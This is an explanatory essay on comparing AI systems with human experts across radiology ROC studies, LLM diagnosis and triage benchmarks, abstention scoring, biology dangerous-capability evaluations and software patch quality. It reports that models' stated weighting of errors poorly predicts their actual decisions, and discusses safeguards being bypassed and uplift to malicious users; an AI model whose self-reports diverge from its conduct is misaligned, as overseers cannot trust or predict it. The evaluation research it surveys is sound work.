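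Simple averaging of sensitivity and specificity introduces little error when readers differ only in skill. Two readers with d′ values of 1.5 and 2.5, each with a threshold midway between the average healthy patient and the average diseased one, have a mean sensitivity and a mean specificity of 83.4%. A reader with the average d′ of 2 and the same midway threshold would score 84.1% on both. Researchers should therefore plot each reader's sensitivity and specificity before choosing a method, to see whether the readers differ in skill or in threshold.

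There is some direct evidence that radiologists can move along an ROC curve. When Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues imposed recall limits, sensitivity fell but d′ hardly changed.

Another approach is to have each reader rate her confidence on every case, which gives her her own curve. Oakden-Rayner dislikes this because most doctors don't rate their confidence at work, and those asked to tend to choose ratings near the ends of the scale. He cites a review of 51 imaging studies, all of which used confidence ratings, although 31 involved tasks where doctors don't normally give them.

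*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses one dataset in which 12 Dutch radiologists scored 150 mammograms from 0 to 100. Because averaging has drawbacks, the paper analyses only the scores of the radiologist with the sixth-highest AUC. This avoids mixing thresholds but makes the result depend heavily on one person.

For two other mammography datasets, Mastrianni and colleagues had only an average point for the radiologists, so they assumed that the radiologists' curve had the same shape as the AI's. The radiologists had a higher AUC than the AI in an American dataset (0.847 to 0.789) and a lower one in a Swedish dataset (0.85 to 0.91). If the radiologists' thresholds varied, their curves are too low in both datasets. Correcting them would widen the radiologists' lead in the American dataset and narrow the AI's lead in the Swedish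 one.

### An AI threshold chosen after the results

A study that describes its readers fairly can still favour the AI if researchers choose the AI's threshold after they know the correct answers. *Human Versus Machine* reviews three common methods, of which the fairest is matching the model's sensitivity or specificity to the doctors'. However, this method usually compares them at only one or two operating points, which the researchers choose.

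A threshold fixed in advance can miss its target by some margin, as happened when Heinlein and colleagues took their melanoma algorithm from one hospital to seven others. Researchers who choose the threshold from the test results can hit their target exactly, but a hospital can't do this for patients it hasn't yet diagnosed. McKinney and colleagues, and Haenssle and colleagues in their 2020 study, avoided this advantage by setting thresholds on separate images.

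## Language models and physicians in diagnosis

The comparisons so far mostly involved yes-or-no questions. A doctor with a new patient has to choose among hundreds of possible diagnoses and decide which tests to order and when to stop. Researchers now compare language models with physicians on this broader task, where how serious an error is also depends on which disease the doctor missed and what she did next.

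### Hard cases with priced tests

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. A physician or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file gives only the information requested. If a requested test result isn't in the file, the model makes up a plausible one.

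Another language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would stay largely the same. Each visit costs $300, and the test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 list.

The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The researchers asked them to complete as many of the 56 most recent cases as they could. Because the cases are published online, the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case.

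Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One tracks the most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks for mistakes. The version in the table runs on OpenAI's o3.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
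| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, lower-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI results cover all 304 cases and the physicians' results cover only 56, but those 56 were not unusually hard. MAI-DxO with no budget limit diagnosed 83.9% of the 56 correctly.

GPT-4o was both cheaper and more accurate than the average physician, and than the most accurate physician, who diagnosed 41% of cases correctly. A different view of how much to spend therefore can't explain the physicians' lower accuracy, since no exchange rate between money and correct diagnoses would favour them. The exchange rate does matter when choosing between settings of MAI-DxO. Raising its accuracy from 79.9% to 85.5% adds about $4,800 per case, or roughly $85,500 for each extra correct diagnosis.

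### Common, dangerous and rare diseases

The journal picks difficult, instructive cases. A few end in a common diagnosis such as Covid-19 pneumonia, but none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless condition. A family doctor's habits suit her own patients, who are very different.

Suppose that of 1,000 patients with the same symptoms, 900 have a common, mild illness, 90 have a dangerous but treatable one and 10 have a rare disease. A sensible doctor first tests for the dangerous illness. If the test is negative, she treats the common one and refers anyone who doesn't improve. Now suppose a patient also has a symptom that is ten times as frequent in the rare disease as in the common illness. The common illness goes from 90 times as likely as the rare disease to 9 times as likely, so it is still a much better guess.

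If a benchmark contains only the 10 patients with the rare disease, this doctor's first guess is wrong every time. Her test for the dangerous illness adds to her bill but doesn't improve her score. She also can't refer anyone, because the exercise allows only questions, tests and a final diagnosis. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that generalists might send such patients to specialists, and ask whether a fairer comparison would be with a whole hospital team.

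Microsoft's team also developed MAI-DxO on 248 earlier cases of the same kind, so they could adapt it to that mix. But that can't be the main reason for the physicians' low score, since GPT-4o had only a short, generic prompt and still got more than twice as many cases right as the physicians. The models probably knew much more about unusual diseases than a generalist working from memory. The benchmark gives little evidence of who would do better with everyday patients, or if the physicians could use their usual references.

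Counting test costs does fix one problem. A system scored only on accuracy could order every available test without penalty, and o3's bill of $7,850 would not affect its score. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer. The standard o3 model ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

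The price of a test is a poor measure of what it does to a patient. Nori and colleagues list invasiveness, risk, discomfort and delay among the factors they left out. In a transcript they published, MAI-DxO ordered a needle biopsy of tissue around the kidney or a major artery, and the benchmark counted the price of the procedure but not the risk of bleeding. The benchmark's grading scale distinguishes a partly correct diagnosis from one that would probably lead to harmful care, but the final score counts both as equally wrong. The benchmark also includes no healthy patients, so it can't measure how often a system diagnoses disease in healthy people.

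*KlinikeBench* (2026), by contrast, penalizes models for skipping tests. To pass a case, a model has to name the right diagnosis, order every required test and ask every essential question. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of the 333 cases correctly but passed only 29.4%, mainly because it often left out required tests. GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% correctly and passed 3.6%. This rule is harsh, since one missing test fails a case however little that test mattered. Still, the results show that a model can identify the disease without doing the checks a careful doctor would want.

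### Scoring dangerous errors separately

Some researchers list the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss and count those separately. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, scored written clinical reasoning at four stages of 20 teaching cases. OpenAI's o1-preview got a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians. But at the first stage, the model included a median of 92% of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which was not significantly more than the physicians included. Only 18 cases had such diagnoses, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

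*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, weighted errors by severity and still found models ahead of generalists. It used 100 real questions that physicians had sent to specialists, along with 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. Following the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend a necessary action rather than recommendations of a harmful one. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so recommending very little would not make a model safe.

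Wu and colleagues also had 101 US generalists write plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. The physicians scored higher with AI, but still below many AI systems working alone. Because they had their usual references even when they couldn't use AI, the result is better evidence of the models' lead than Microsoft's benchmark is. But the physicians were again generalists answering questions meant for specialists, and they may have left steps out of their written plans that they would have taken anyway. No patient received the advice, so the scores measure potential harm as judged by experts.

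### Health chatbots and missed emergencies

The two kinds of error are easier to tell apart in triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer tool that OpenAI had launched in January 2026. The tool had to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department.

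ChatGPT Health was right in about 66% of its 480 responses to cases with one correct answer. It under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%) and over-triaged the patient in 83 of 128 responses to cases that could have been managed at home (64.8%). The under-triaged emergencies make up a fifth of all the errors, but 72% of the weighted total if each counts ten times as much as any other error.

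The tool was neither too cautious nor too relaxed overall, but its ratings leaned toward the middle of the scale, as they would if it were designed to minimize how many levels it was off by. That aim is reasonable when every step on the scale matters equally, but here the last step can decide whether someone survives. In borderline cases where either of the two most urgent levels was acceptable, the tool chose the less urgent one 72.7% of the time.

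The 51.6% figure comes from only four patient descriptions, covering asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six general-purpose models. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergencies in different formats.

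| Format | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 16.7% |
| Patient's own words, free answer | 50.0% |
| Patient's own words, answer as a letter | 20.8% |

All the free-form answers that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't do the tests. The scoring had no category for a conditional plan, so it often recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". The dermatology studies had a similar problem when they scored a decision to biopsy as a diagnosis of cancer.

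One physician reviewed a sample of the free answers, rated 20 of 23 as safe, and doubted that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. This is only one opinion, and if the original label is right, the models have a real weakness, because they under-triaged the asthma case without test results most of the time in every format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that each format produced new answers, so they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

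A November 2026 study of questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, reports both under-triage and over-triage for newer models. Each model gave 150 responses. In the last row of the table, under-triage counts as ten times as bad as over-triage, and responses with no clear recommendation are left out.

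| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or acceptable | 133 | 123 | 113 |
| Under-triage | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| Over-triage | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| No clear recommendation | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Cost at ten to one | 78 | 150 | 211 |

ChatGPT-5.5 was more accurate than Grok 4.1 (88.7% versus 75.3%). The models over-triaged at similar rates, so most of the difference came from under-triage, the more dangerous error. If one under-triage counts as much as ten over-triages, Grok 4.1's weighted error total is 2.7 times that of ChatGPT-5.5.

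A chatbot's stated confidence may not help users spot when it has under-triaged an emergency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence every time, as they did for nearly all their other answers.

### Inferring a model's costs from its decisions

A language model that chooses between clearing a patient and sending her for tests also weighs missed illness against unnecessary testing, whether or not its instructions specify the weights. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated those weights from models' decisions. Chan and colleagues had to reconstruct what radiologists believed about each patient, but researchers can ask a language model for the probability of disease.

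The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all now more than a year old. The models judged whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, a fever, or colic (in crying infants). For each patient, the researchers asked the model for the probability of the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They counted a "no" to the first question as deferral.

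As in the earlier formula for the decision threshold, diagnosing the condition has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and ruling it out has one of p × c_FN. Deferring adds a third option with a fixed cost, c_D, and is cheapest when

c_D / c_FN < p < 1 − c_D / c_FP.

If the penalty is 1 for a false positive, 5 for a false negative and 0.3 for a deferral, the model should rule out the condition when its probability is below 6%, diagnose it above 70% and defer in between. The relative penalties can also be inferred from the thresholds. If a model defers for every patient between 6% and 70%, the penalty for a deferral must be 0.3 times the penalty for a false positive and 0.06 times the penalty for a false negative, which makes a false negative five times as bad as a false positive.

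Real language models are less consistent, so Yamin and colleagues used a logit model, which assumes that actions with lower expected penalties are more likely but not certain. With the penalties above and a 10% chance of disease, the expected penalties are 0.9 for diagnosing, 0.5 for ruling out and 0.3 for deferring. The logit model makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to minus its expected penalty, which gives 23%, 35% and 42%. The researchers then searched for the penalties that made the language model's actual decisions most likely.

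The result depends on whether a model acts on the probabilities it reports. Small errors in those probabilities seem to matter little. When the researchers averaged five reported probabilities instead of using one, the estimated cost ratios typically changed by less than 2%.

### Stated costs and actual decisions

Yamin and colleagues also asked each model how much weight each kind of error should get. The table shows how often a model's decisions matched the best action under different sets of weights, given the probabilities it had reported.

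| | GPT-5, high | GPT-5, minimal | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the model stated | 58.0% | 24.2% | 41.2% | 54.8% |
| Costs inferred from its decisions | 74.6% | 82.2% | 73.1% | 61.3% |
| Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt | 100.0% | 86.9% | 94.5% | 85.0% |

The models' stated costs predicted their decisions poorly. For all four models, the stated cost of a false negative relative to a false positive was higher than their decisions implied. The mismatch was largest for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, where the stated costs matched none of its decisions and the inferred costs matched 98.6%.

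The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, which were bound to match the decisions better because the researchers had fitted them to those decisions. The researchers had also asked the model what the costs *should* be in a system for supporting clinical decisions, and a doctor asked the same question might also describe an ideal that she doesn't follow. Still, someone who relied on the model's answer to predict its behaviour would often be wrong.

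The inferred penalties also changed with the prompt. In some tasks, the models deferred almost every time, as though deferring carried almost no penalty. When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, even one the model had given earlier, the models deferred less often and the implied penalty for deferring rose. A hospital that adds risk estimates to its prompts could therefore unintentionally change how a model weighs errors.

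Telling the models how much weight to give each type of error worked only partly. The weight ratios implied by their decisions usually moved in the right direction, but they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had the most such failures, while Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. After the instructions, 74% to 77% of the models' decisions matched the weights inferred from those decisions. The models were therefore fairly consistent, but they often used different weights from those in the prompt.

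A language model compared with physicians has its own way of weighing errors. Its weights may differ from both the physicians' weights and the weights in its answers when it is asked about them. To check, researchers would have to estimate the model's weights from the decisions it makes with the same prompt that patients or doctors will use.

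## Biology benchmarks: experts who decline to answer, and safety thresholds

The language models that Yamin and colleagues tested could defer a decision about a patient. Similarly, a test-taker can abstain, or decline to answer. Scientists often do this at work, because a wrong answer can waste weeks in the laboratory, while after saying "I don't know" they only have to spend time looking something up. Most tests give no credit for abstaining, so an expert who abstains when unsure scores lower than an equally knowledgeable one who guesses.

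AI developers use some biology benchmarks to judge whether a model could help someone cause biological harm, and they often compare the model's score with experts' scores. Anything that lowers the experts' scores makes the model look more dangerous in that comparison.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −k for a wrong answer. Someone who thinks her best answer has a probability p of being right can expect it to earn

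p − (1 − p) × k

points. This is more than the 0 points for declining when p × (1 + k) > k, and therefore when

p > k / (1 + k).

This is the earlier decision threshold, with a wrong answer replacing the false alarm and a missed point replacing the missed cancer. With a penalty of 1, she should answer only if she is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. Plain accuracy sets the penalty k to zero, so any answer with some chance of being right is better than none.

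Two biologists who each know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions, and have no idea about the other 40, can still get different scores. If one guesses on those 40, she gets about 10 right, for an accuracy of 70%. If the other declines to answer them, the score is 60%. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the guesser's 30 wrong answers would bring her down to 40 points, and the other biologist would still have 60. A penalty of one third of a point would give them the same score, because a blind guess among four options would then be worth nothing on average.

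Some exams penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions several Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. Students usually know the rule in advance and can decide how sure they need to be to answer.

### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models state falsehoods with confidence partly because developers judge them by tests that don't penalize wrong answers. They prove that when a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, declining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, which rates replies to real users from 1 to 10, might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained false statements.

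*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The last row gives the results after the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
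| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right when told to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but its error rate was also 56 points higher. GPT-5-mini therefore did better if a wrong answer does at least a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Evidently it could answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini, and had scored lower because it had a higher confidence threshold for answering.

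Kalai and colleagues also show how judging models only by accuracy can discourage developers from making them more reliable. They had four leading models, including GPT-5, answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question.

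Their solution is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. So far, models don't adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero unless they used the consistency check. A model that answered nothing would have scored zero. The researchers acknowledge two drawbacks. People rarely tell a chatbot how bad a mistake would be, so a test that states the penalty is less like ordinary use. A single penalty also treats all wrong answers as equally harmful.

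### Was PaperQA2 superhuman?

LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology tasks from the research non-profit FutureHouse, let people and models decline to answer. One part, LitQA2, has 248 multiple-choice questions about findings that appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. One of the options is that there is insufficient information. The researchers meant some questions to be unanswerable, as real scientific questions sometimes are.

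When a test-taker can decline to answer, three measures are useful. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, precision is the share of answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of questions answered. Accuracy is therefore precision multiplied by coverage.

In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested a system called PaperQA2 on LitQA2. PaperQA2 searches for papers, has a language model summarize and rank the relevant passages, and answers from the best of them. For comparison, nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science each answered some of the questions. The last four rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

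| | Humans | PaperQA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 73.8% | 85.2% |
| Accuracy | 67.7% | 66.0% |
| Coverage | 92% | 78% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 24 | 12 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | 44 | 54 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −4 | 30 |

"Superhuman" is right for precision but not for accuracy. The difference in precision is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0036). Humans were slightly ahead on accuracy, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.66). *Aviary* (2024), a later paper on training such systems, correctly describes the result as superhuman precision and human-level accuracy. FutureHouse's *PaperQA2* announcement (Rodriques, 2024) instead claimed "higher accuracy than PhD and postdoc-level biology researchers".

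The humans were slightly more accurate, but PaperQA2's results are better for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a seventh as much harm as a right one does good. Most scientists searching the literature would surely think it does more harm than that.

However, the humans had a reason to guess. Skarlinski and colleagues paid them $3 to $6 for each question they completed, plus a bonus for each right answer, and deducted nothing for wrong ones. The bonus equalled the basic rate for people who scored at least 80% overall, half that rate for those between 60% and 80%, and $1 for those below 60%. Someone in the middle group with a basic rate of $6 therefore earned an extra $3 for a right answer, so a one-in-four guess was worth 75 cents on average, while declining earned no bonus. The researchers instructed PaperQA2, by contrast, to reply that it could not answer if it lacked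 the information. In effect, the two sides weighed wrong answers differently against declining, and each responded accordingly.

Guessing could explain the whole gap in precision, but only if the humans guessed often. If they guessed blindly on 17 of every 100 questions and got a quarter of those right, declining those questions instead would have raised their precision to about 85%, the same as PaperQA2's. They would then have answered about 75 questions and got 63 right, compared with PaperQA2's 66. But 17 blind guesses in 100 seems high for people who had up to a week for each set of 20 to 40 questions and could use any online tool and their institutions' journal subscriptions. The researchers asked them not to use AI but couldn't enforce this.

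The researchers partly chose PaperQA2's balance between precision and accuracy. It was most precise when it answered from 15 summarized passages and most accurate when it answered from 5. They made a similar choice when they set the threshold for ContraCrow, a related system that looks for claims contradicted by other papers. At that threshold, 88% of the contradictions it reported were real, and it wrongly flagged 7% of the claims that were not contradicted. Half the claims in the test were contradicted, so these figures imply that it missed about half of the contradictions.

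In another task, a system built on PaperQA2 wrote encyclopedia articles about human genes. Experts checked statements from these articles and from Wikipedia's articles on the same genes, without knowing which was which. Cited sources supported 83.0% of the system's statements and 61.5% of Wikipedia's. Among statements with a citation, the figures were 86.1% and 71.2%. The system did better on both measures, although Wikipedia's volunteers were not experts taking a test.

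### The same tasks in 2026

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems have come close to the maximum score on some parts of LAB-Bench and passed human level on others, including planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA. However, it repeats an earlier caution about the human results for that task.

Their new benchmark has more than 1,900 tasks, and models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the corresponding parts of the original. The models often have to find the right paper or database entry themselves, and searching specialized databases remains one of the hardest tasks. The models tested include Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

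The new format also changes how much a model can gain by guessing. Models now write their own answers to the literature questions instead of choosing from a list, so a blind guess is almost never right. For questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the instructions call for a single error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several possible changes. This stops a model from earning credit by listing everything that might have gone wrong. But a wrong answer still scores no lower than a blank one, so even a low-confidence answer is worth giving.

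### Expert scores as a safety threshold

Developers also test new models for dangerous knowledge and publish the results in model reports, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting the chemical and biological tests. In one of its examples, the developer worries that a model might give PhD-level laboratory advice to a small group with little training that wants to cause harm. The developer therefore tests the model on questions about laboratory problems and compares its score with a human baseline.

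A low score is usually more informative than a high one. In the example, people with an undergraduate science background average 60% on a fairly easy test. A model that scores lower than they do probably lacks expert-level skill, so the developer treats a score under 60% as strong evidence that the dangerous ability is absent. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the ability is present, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. After a score above 60%, the developer would run further tests.

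Other evaluations use experts as the baseline. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 by researchers at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and elsewhere, asks about problems in virology experiments. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures relevant practical knowledge and not whether a model could help with an attack from start to finish. The test's designers reported that expert virologists averaged about 22%, although they could use the internet and received questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and its predecessor o1 scored 35%, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

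Strict scoring helps explain why the experts scored only 22%. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question had five statements and an expert judged each one correctly 75% of the time, with independent mistakes. She would get the whole question right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Raising her accuracy on each statement by ten points, to 85%, would raise her score by twenty points, to 44%.

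This format also penalizes caution. A test-taker can't decline to judge a single statement, because leaving it unmarked counts as calling it incorrect. Suppose an expert thinks a statement is 70% likely to be correct but marks only those she is at least 80% sure of. If she leaves it unmarked, her chance of getting that part right falls from 70% to 30%, and her chance of getting the whole question right falls by more than half. In a laboratory, though, recommending only fixes she is sure of may be sensible.

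Changing the test's format can hide real differences between models. OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and o1 scored 59% on it, so the newer model seemed to have no advantage. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may be about as high as a model could score on that version. Their comparison is imperfect because OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one.

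Results for newer models can also be hard to compare with the experts' score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that don't need images. It also notes that each expert answered a set of questions chosen for that expert. The virologists would presumably have done worse outside their own fields, so in this respect their average is a demanding baseline for a model that has to answer everything.

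### Cautious experts make a model look more dangerous

An invented example shows how declining to answer questions can change a safety decision. A group of experts would get 60 of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all. When they can decline, they answer only the 50 they are surest about and get 45 right. A model answers all 100.

| | Experts, no declining | Experts, free to decline | Model |
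|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 | 52 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 | 48 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% | 52% |
| Precision | 60% | 90% | 52% |

If the developer counts a declined question as wrong, the model scores seven points higher than the experts who were free to decline, but it would score eight points lower than the same experts if they had to answer every question. A developer who used expert accuracy as the threshold for extra safeguards would reach opposite conclusions in the two cases, even though the model and the experts' knowledge were the same.

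Poorly motivated experts have the same effect. A virologist paid a flat fee, with no reason to spend half an hour on a hard question, may give up after five minutes. Her low score then reflects how hard she tried, and rescoring with a different penalty would not correct it. The LitQA2 bonuses gave people a reason to keep looking, even if they also encouraged guessing. How much baseline participants earn, and what for, also matters in software tests.

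Setting a baseline too low is cautious, which some people might welcome when the possible harm is so severe. But it can also lead a developer to withhold useful help from legitimate biologists. And once every new model easily beats the baseline, passing it no longer distinguishes the more dangerous models from the rest. McCaslin and colleagues say that thorough reporting should help governments and others avoid both too much and too little caution.

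Experts may be the wrong comparison if the concern is about novices. A model can perform well below a leading virologist and still provide far more information than someone with a general science degree could find with a search engine. Human uplift studies address that concern more directly by measuring how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already have. A novice who can't use the model's advice would show little improvement, however well the model scores on a benchmark.

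### Users who tolerate failure can make a weaker model matter

Experts decline to answer partly because mistakes waste their time and money, damage their reputations, and could hurt someone. A malicious user may care much less about some of these consequences. That would make his k lower in the earlier formula, so he would want an answer at a confidence level where a responsible expert would decline to give one. A model less reliable than an expert could therefore still be useful to him.

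A less reliable model can still help someone who is able to try several of its answers. If an expert's advice is right 60% of the time and a model's is right 30% of the time, the expert is more reliable. But if someone could try five of the model's answers, and its errors were independent, at least one would be right 83% of the time.

This calculation makes the model look more useful than it probably is. A model often repeats the same mistake, and a novice may not be able to tell which of five answers is right. Failed attempts also take time and may attract attention. Reliability matters much more when a task has many steps and an error in any of them ruins the result. With 20 steps, advice that is right 90% of the time at each step would be right at every step only 12% of the time. A score below the experts' is therefore some evidence of safety, but how strong that evidence is depends on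 how easily a user could notice and correct the model's errors.

Precision is the better measure for a scientist looking for trustworthy answers, but it can be misleading in a safety test. Accuracy is more relevant when a user doesn't mind wrong answers, and developers should measure it with the model trying to answer every question. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on factual questions was 16.0% by default and 21.8% when the researchers told it to guess, so a safety test that used the default figure would understate what a persistent user could get out of the model.

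Developers also train models to refuse dangerous questions, and a test that counts refusals as wrong answers makes the model seem less knowledgeable. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some model reports give results only for versions with these safeguards, which may understate how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed them. The proposed standard would therefore have developers state which safeguards were active and how they tried to get the model's best performance. Experts who decline to answer have the opposite effect on the safety judgement, because they lower the human score and make the model look more dangerous by comparison.

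### What developers disclose about baselines

STREAM, the proposed standard, has 28 criteria, which the researchers refined with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. With a human baseline, a developer following STREAM would report who the participants were, how it recruited them and got them to perform well, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. These details would let readers judge whether the experts were cautious, rushed or badly paid. The developer would also report which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. A developer that chose a baseline afterwards could pick one that its model had not reached.

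Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports gave human scores on the test but no confidence intervals. The Google DeepMind report gave confidence intervals but compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models.

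Without human scores, readers could see that Gemini had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and possibly level on the other three. Its lead on the virology test is weak evidence that it knows more virology than the experts, because they took a harder version in which they had to find every correct statement, while Gemini had only to choose one answer.

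Each report had useful details that the others lacked. Of the 23 criteria in the reviewers' summary, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting that many on every test. OpenAI's report, for example, met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions about biological risks. For the protocol test, it clearly explained that OpenAI had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. None of the three reports included example questions from the biological and chemical tests, a full account of how the developer had prompted the model, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusions.

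Three reports from a few months of 2025 can't show what developers disclose now, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. All three reviewers helped to write the standard, and deciding whether a report meets a criterion takes some judgement. They tried to limit this problem by having two people assess most of the tests independently and by inviting the companies to object. The standard covers only how well a developer describes its tests, so a developer could meet every criterion with a baseline of hurried, underpaid experts if it disclosed those conditions.

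## Software tasks: passing tests and writing code that maintainers accept

Most benchmarks for AI programmers run automated tests on the finished code and give credit if it passes them all. A professional working on a shared program should also make her code readable, documented and free of hidden side effects, because other people will have to maintain it. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) notes that passing the tests is a necessary first step, but that tests capture only the behaviour they cover.

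The extra work can also make a developer look slow. Suppose she fixes a bug in 40 minutes, then spends another 35 on documentation and checking for side effects. Her test score is the same as if she had stopped after 40 minutes, but her recorded time is nearly twice as long.

### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to merge, or accept into the program. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had two results that seemed to conflict. The model Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of software tasks that take people an hour, yet experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined whether automated scoring could help explain the apparent conflict.

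The researchers gave the model 18 real tasks from two large projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. In 38% of attempts, the model's code passed all the developers' tests. The researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that was ready to merge.

| Problem | 4 changes that passed the tests | 11 changes that failed them |
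|---|---|---|
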